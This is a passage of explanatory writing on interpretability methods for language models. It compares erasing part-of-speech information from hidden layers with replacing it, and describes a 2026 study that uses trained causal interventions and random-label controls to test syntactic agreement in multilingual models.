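Erasure is also an imperfect guide to where a model computes something. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Later layers had restored most of the information, perhaps from nonlinear traces or neighbouring words. An early layer can therefore seem unimportant because later layers restore what was erased from it.

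Replacing information in a hidden state can reveal more than deleting it, because the altered state may stay closer to what the model normally produces. One example is Chen and Chin's swaps between verbs such as "expect" and "think", which link the structural probe to the model's internal processing, but not yet to the words it predicts.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains interventions on pairs of contrasting sentences in several languages. It first checks that the models prefer the right word in each context, which they do at least 90% of the time on 115 of 128 sentence templates. It also includes a control with random labels, because a trained intervention, like a probe, might learn an arbitrary association.

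In "The flight to the islands was late", a convincing intervention would change "was" to "were" when it makes "flight" plural, but leave "was" unchanged when it makes "islands" singular.
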